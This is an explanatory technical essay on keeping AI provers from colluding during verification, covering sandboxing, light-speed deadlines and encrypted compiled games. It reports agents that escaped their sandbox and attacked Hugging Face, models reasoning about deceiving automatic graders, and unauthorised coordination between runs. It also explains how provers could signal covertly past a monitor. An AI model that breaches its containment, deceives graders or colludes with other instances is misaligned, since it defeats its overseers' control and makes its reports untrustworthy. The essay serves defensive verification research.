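The evidence for the full scheme is thin. It comes from a single-author preprint that tested small open models, which completed only 67% of planning tasks and 60% of tool-use tasks correctly, compared with 98% for one kind of group decision. In Tailor's comparison of defences, the fixed message format reduced the decoder's advantage to zero without any proofs. Tailor argues that the proofs matter against adversaries that adapt, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the proofs add. The fixed format therefore looks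 like the first part to adopt for a verifier that has to forward text.

### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI's August 2026 report describes how it was changing its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the network changes are meant to stop agents from getting out. Technical controls now block high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks. Code in these runs must execute inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster.

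For two provers, the changes to shared services matter more. OpenAI had already stopped giving new runs the shared package-store credential in July, and it says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. The cached-page service needs the same care. If one run's request can add a page that another run can find, the service should be marked both R and M in Kemmerer's matrix.

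OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to cover training and evaluation of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concerning action. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Some of the plan was unfinished in August, including a tool for stopping evaluations across the company and a framework that would make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate.

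OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the attack, but a sixty-round verification session can end in ten minutes, possibly before the monitor flags anything. A verifier could still use such a monitor by withholding its verdict until the review is complete and discarding any suspicious session. The verifier would then need to know how often the monitor misses a leak, and a single bit passed between two provers gives the monitor much less to detect than a message board with 70,000 entries.

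Reading the models' reasoning may help, since OpenAI found that its own models' reasoning was very explicit about their attempts to deceive automatic graders. But a prover that had prepared its signal beforehand would have little to reason about.

OpenAI also plans to train its agents to withstand messages that reach them through unverified channels. This training could make a receiving prover less likely to act on a note it finds. But a verifier can't count it towards a soundness bound, because the bound has to hold even for provers that deliberately look for notes.

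## Replacing the sandbox with distance or encryption

A verifier that relies on a sandbox has to know everything the provers share. Two other methods avoid this requirement. The verifier can place the provers so far apart that no signal could pass between them before they answer, or it can put both sets of questions to a single prover in encrypted form, so that the prover cannot read them. Both methods are backed by proofs and are practical for short answers looked up in a prepared table. For text that a language model writes on the spot, the first needs distances larger than the Earth's diameter, and the second takes minutes to produce the first word.

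### A deadline set by the speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Suppose two verifiers, each with one prover nearby, send their questions at the same moment. If prover 2's answer reaches its verifier before light could have carried prover 1's question there, prover 2 answered without knowing that question. This holds whatever cables, files or hidden radios the provers have. The verifiers don't need to know exactly where the provers are, because the calculation uses only the verifiers' own positions and clocks.

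Asadi and colleagues remark that physical separation may be unrealistic to enforce. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues enforced it for a fraction of a microsecond at a time in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020, published in Nature in 2021). Their provers claimed to know a three-colouring of a graph with 588 vertices and 1,097 edges, and had to convince the verifiers without revealing the colouring.

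Before each round, the provers agree on a fresh shuffle of the colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and on two lists that give a number for every vertex. The two numbers for a vertex add up to its colour, counting modulo 3, so neither list reveals anything alone. Each verifier then names an edge and one of the lists, and its prover returns that list's numbers for the two ends of the edge. The verifiers use two tests:

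- One time in five, they name the same edge but different lists. Adding the answers gives the colours of the two ends, which must differ.
- Otherwise, they name the same list and two edges that share a vertex (sometimes the same edge twice). The provers must give the same number for the shared vertex.

These tests serve the same purpose as the tails and heads rounds of the four-vertex protocol. The verifiers also pass the two-clerks test, since they share random choices beforehand and compare answers only afterwards.

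In one set-up the two verifier-prover pairs stood 60 metres apart, which light crosses in 200 nanoseconds, and every exchange took at most 192. In the other they were 390 metres apart, which light crosses in 1,300 nanoseconds, and the exchanges took 840. Each session had about half a million rounds and took about one second at the short distance and two at the long one. According to the proof, provers without a valid colouring would pass that many rounds with probability at most e^-100, or about 4 in 10^44. The experimenters used honest provers, so they measured the timing and took the security level from the theorem.

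Rounds began at least two microseconds apart, long enough for the provers to tell each other about earlier questions. This doesn't help them, because each round's questions are new.

The exchanges were so fast because the questions and answers were very short. Alikhani and colleagues simplified a protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019), in which each prover replies with two three-valued digits. Earlier protocols required the provers to send far too much data to meet such a deadline.

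The proof covers provers that share only ordinary information, which is enough for AI instances on ordinary computers. Alikhani and colleagues thought the protocol appeared secure against entangled provers but had no proof, whereas *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as vulnerable. A three-prover version with such a proof would have needed about 2 × 10^18 rounds for this graph, which would take thousands of years.

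Weng and colleagues instead had one prover send scrambled colours for every vertex while the other revealed the two ends of a single edge. Entangled provers can change a scrambled colour undetected about half the time, so the verifiers need only about twice as many rounds as they would if such changes were impossible. At a distance of 300 metres, every answer arrived within 880 nanoseconds, under the limit of 1,000, and a session on a graph of the same size took 0.22 seconds. Their proof assumes that dishonest provers start each round from a definite but invalid colouring.

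### How far apart two language models would have to be

The minimum distance is the time allowed for an answer multiplied by the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second.

| Time allowed for an answer | Minimum distance between verifiers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 192 nanoseconds | 58 m | The shorter experiment |
| 840 nanoseconds | 252 m | The longer experiment |
| 42.5 milliseconds | 12,742 km | The diameter of the Earth |
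| 1 second | 299,792 km | 78% of the way to the Moon |
| 10 minutes | 180 million km | Farther than the Sun |

Verifiers on opposite sides of the Earth would therefore need each answer within about 42 milliseconds. In Fahey's tests through a gateway, one provider took 386 milliseconds on average even when it had cached the start of the prompt, and light travels 116,000 kilometres in that time. Verifiers on Earth could not use this method with an instance that thinks for ten minutes before answering.

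The deadline also gives no partial protection. If an answer arrives late, the timing doesn't limit how many bits could have passed between the instances, so the verifier can't use the 2^ℓ bound to compensate with extra rounds.

But a prover can do its slow work before the questions arrive. In the experiment by Alikhani and colleagues, the provers were programmable chips with the graph, the colouring and the shared random numbers already in memory. They took eight nanoseconds to work out an answer, and most of the delay came from the optical links. The experimenters think better hardware could allow the two pairs to be within about a metre of each other.

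A language model could similarly spend hours preparing a formal proof of its claim and then load it into two such chips. In principle, this would work for any claim in NP, since all such claims can be converted into three-colouring problems. However, the experimenters estimated that their hardware could handle about 5,000 vertices and 10,000 edges in ten seconds, and that improvements might raise both numbers to around 100,000. Translating a program into a graph takes several vertices for each elementary logical step, so even the larger graph could represent only a short computation. The verifier also could not ask an instance to explain itself, because the chips can only look up prepared answers.

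### One prover and two keys

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without being able to read it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

In 2000, Aiello and colleagues proposed using encryption to replace separated provers with a single one. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) describes the method. The verifier draws the questions for all the provers, encrypts each under its own fresh key and sends them to one prover. The prover computes the answers under encryption and returns them to the verifier, which decrypts and checks them. Nobody has to keep two instances apart, so shared files, caches and hardware no longer matter, provided the prover can't access the verifier's keys.

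The method had no security proof, and Aiello and colleagues withdrew their paper before the conference where they were due to present it. Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold explained the difficulty in 2004. Encryption prevents the prover from passing information between the two roles, but this protection is weaker than isolation.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the questions and y₁ the first decrypted answer. Secure encryption does guarantee that the probability of each value of y₁ given x₁ is practically the same for every x₂, and likewise with the roles exchanged. A strategy that meets this condition exactly is called *no-signalling*. If the first answer tended to change when the second question changed, an eavesdropper could learn about an encrypted second question without its key, which secure encryption rules out. They would invent a first question, encrypt it under their own key, give both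 to the prover and decrypt the first answer.

The condition limits each answer separately but not how the two answers fit together. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum illustrate this with a two-prover test for three-colouring that works like the one for the four-vertex graph. Imagine a dishonest strategy that somehow has access to both questions:

- If the vertices are the same, it picks a random colour and gives it as both answers.
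- If they differ, it picks two different colours at random and gives one as each answer.

Each answer is equally likely to be red, green or blue, whatever the other prover was asked, so neither prover's answer reveals anything about the other's question. Yet the strategy passes every round even when the claim is false. It breaks isolation in the same way as the random bit in the CHSH example.

### Encryption that allows the trick

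Dwork and her co-authors asked whether any encryption scheme would let an attacker use this strategy without being able to read the questions. In *Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (2016), Dodis, Halevi and colleagues found that some do, assuming only that *learning with errors* is hard. This is the problem of solving a large set of linear equations after someone has added a little noise to them.

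Dodis and colleagues started from an existing scheme for joint computation, in which two people must combine their keys to read a result. Applying each key to its own part of the encrypted result gives a number, and the rounded sum of the two numbers is the result. They noticed that rounding the numbers before adding them nearly always gives the same result. With a small adjustment, each key then yields a random bit, but the two bits together encode a function of both encrypted inputs. The prover can choose that function without reading either input.

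In the colouring test, a useful function would make the two answers equal when both questions are about the same vertex and different otherwise. Dodis and colleagues report that encryption of this type can completely break the method of Aiello and colleagues when a verifier applies that method to a simple two-prover colouring protocol.

Their first scheme requires both keys to share some public random numbers, and their second avoids this by making stronger assumptions. A verifier could choose a scheme with no known trick of this kind, but that wouldn't prove that none exists. Dodis and colleagues also define *spooky-free* encryption, which rules such tricks out. They built a homomorphic version, but only from tools that already provide short proofs of the same claims, so it was of little use for this purpose. In *Succinct Spooky Free Compilers Are Not Black Box Sound* (2017), Brakerski,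 Kalai and Perlman found further limits on what such encryption can be shown to guarantee.

### Protocols that survive every no-signalling strategy

Kalai, Raz and Rothblum changed the protocol instead of the encryption. They proved that the method of Aiello and colleagues is safe if the original multi-prover protocol is sound even against provers that use no-signalling strategies, and they built such a protocol for any deterministic computation. For a computation of t steps on an input of length n, the number of provers grows as a power of log t, and the verifier's work grows as n times a power of log t. An honest prover's work is polynomial in t, which is more than the computation itself requires but still feasible.

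The repair limits which claims can be proved. No-signalling strategies satisfy simple linear conditions, so a computer can find the best one by solving a linear program (maximising a quantity under linear constraints). If a protocol is sound against all of them, this calculation settles whether the claim is true. These protocols therefore cannot prove claims outside EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, whereas ordinary multi-prover proofs cover NEXP. For claims of everyday size, they cover problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time but are not expected to cover all of NP. They can prove that a program prints a given output, but the general method doesn't extend to the claim that a large graph has a three-colouring.

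Tsuyoshi Ito showed that two provers held to this standard can prove only statements in PSPACE, the same as one prover. The extra power comes from using more than two provers, which is easy here because one real prover plays all the roles.

The encryption must also be stronger for longer answers. The proof requires that nobody can break it in about 2^a steps, where a is the combined length of the answers in bits. This condition is mild when the answers are colours but becomes severe when they are paragraphs. Dwork, Naor and Rothblum (2016) later obtained a two-message system from a more standard assumption, for the smaller class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

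### Encrypting only the first question

A different repair is to ask the questions one at a time. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, convert any one-round test for two separated provers into a conversation with one prover, now often called a *compiled game*:

1. The verifier draws both questions and sends the first one encrypted.
2. The prover computes an answer under encryption and returns it, still encrypted.
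3. The verifier sends the second question unencrypted.
4. The prover answers it unencrypted, and the verifier decrypts the first answer and checks the pair.

The prover has to commit to its first answer before it sees the second question, so it can't coordinate its two answers as the spooky strategy does. When it answers the second question, it still can't read the first question.

For the four-vertex graph, this restores the limit of 11/12, plus an amount that longer keys make negligible. The proof works by saving the prover's state after step 2 and restarting it once for each possible second question. The four replies form a list of colours, one per vertex. This list can't noticeably depend on the first question, or it would reveal something about an encrypted message. The prover also fixed its first answer without knowing the second question, so two separated provers could do just as well.

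The general proof requires encryption that withstands attacks of about 2^(q+a) steps, where q and a are the lengths in bits of the first question and its answer. For the four-vertex graph, this adds only a factor of 16. If the question and answer total 125 characters of ordinary text, or 1,000 bits, the factor is 2^1,000, and the verifier needs much longer keys. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues show that some tests avoid this growth, such as those with two independent questions.

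The method was designed to test quantum computers. In a compiled CHSH test, an honest quantum prover can beat the 75% limit, while a prover on an ordinary computer can exceed it by only a negligible amount. The restarting argument fails for quantum provers because nobody can save a copy of a general quantum state. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) proves a limit on quantum provers' scores too, for any suitable encryption scheme. *Computational Bell Inequalities* (2025) places the same protocol in a wider framework and states how large an ordinary circuit the encryption must withstand. A verifier questioning a language model on ordinary hardware needs only the original bound.

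### The cost of writing under encryption

The second instance in a compiled game runs at normal speed, but the first must compute its answer under encryption. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system that runs an encrypted model with eight billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. For an input of 128 tokens, an earlier system called THOR took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Themis was 4.51 times as fast, so one pass through the model takes about 366 seconds, or 2.9 seconds per input token, which is enough to choose one new token. Without encryption, the same chip would complete the pass in well under a tenth of a second.

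At that speed, 60 rounds of the colouring protocol with one-token answers would take about 6 hours, and 159 rounds would take about 16. A 150-word answer has perhaps 200 tokens, and repeating the full pass for each token would take about 20 hours.

Ordinary services avoid this repetition by storing the attention state of earlier tokens. *Cachemir* (2026) does the same under encryption, for models of up to eight billion parameters. Its total running times are estimates based on measurements of separate parts of the model. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several accelerators but still describes encrypted inference as demanding in computation and memory. All these models are far smaller than the leading models a verifier would most want to question.

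When the prover chooses its next word, it can't see which word it has picked, so it can't simply look up that word's numerical representation and continue. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) works around this by arranging the vocabulary so that words with similar meanings are neighbours. The usual encryption for language models computes only approximately, and this arrangement makes a small error more likely to produce a related word. That helps in conversation, but an honest prover that slipped from "red" to "green", which are also related words, could fail a colouring test on a true claim.

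Encryption, like distance, becomes much less demanding if the model prepares its answers beforehand. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum point out that their method works with *private information retrieval*, a simpler tool that fetches an entry from a table without revealing to the table's owner which entry it was. A model could write the table at full speed, and only the lookups would have to run under encryption. The verifier could again ask only questions with prepared answers.

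### Physics or a hard problem

| | Distance | All questions encrypted | Only the first question encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof assumes | No signal travels faster than light | The encryption is hard to break | The encryption is hard to break |
| What the verifier must protect | Its positions and clocks | Its keys | Its keys |
| Provers covered | Any computing power, but no entanglement in the 2020 proof | Any that can't break the encryption | Any on ordinary computers that can't break the encryption |
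| Claims covered | Any with a suitable test for separated provers | Deterministic computations | Any with a suitable one-round test, with stronger encryption for longer questions |
| Main obstacle for language models | Answers within 42 milliseconds on Earth | Every answer computed under encryption | First answer computed under encryption |

Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues call the usual assumption that separated devices do not communicate "non-falsifiable", and ask how anyone could be sure that the provers have no hidden channel. With a light-speed deadline, the verifier can replace most of that assumption by measuring a distance and a time. The verifier must still trust its instruments, which in the longer experiment included GPS-synchronised clocks.

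A more intelligent prover still can't send signals faster than light, but it might be able to break encryption. The verifier has to assume that a prover more capable than itself can neither solve a problem that has defeated human experts nor find a mistake in the software that encrypts the questions. The prover has to break the encryption before it answers, so if somebody breaks it ten years later, they can read the old questions but the verdicts are still valid.

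Neither distance nor encryption stops a verifier from leaking information through its own choice of questions. If the verifier in a compiled game decrypts the first answer and uses it to choose the second question, the prover can encode part of the encrypted first question in that answer without reading the question. The verifier's choice of second question then reveals that part to the prover unencrypted.
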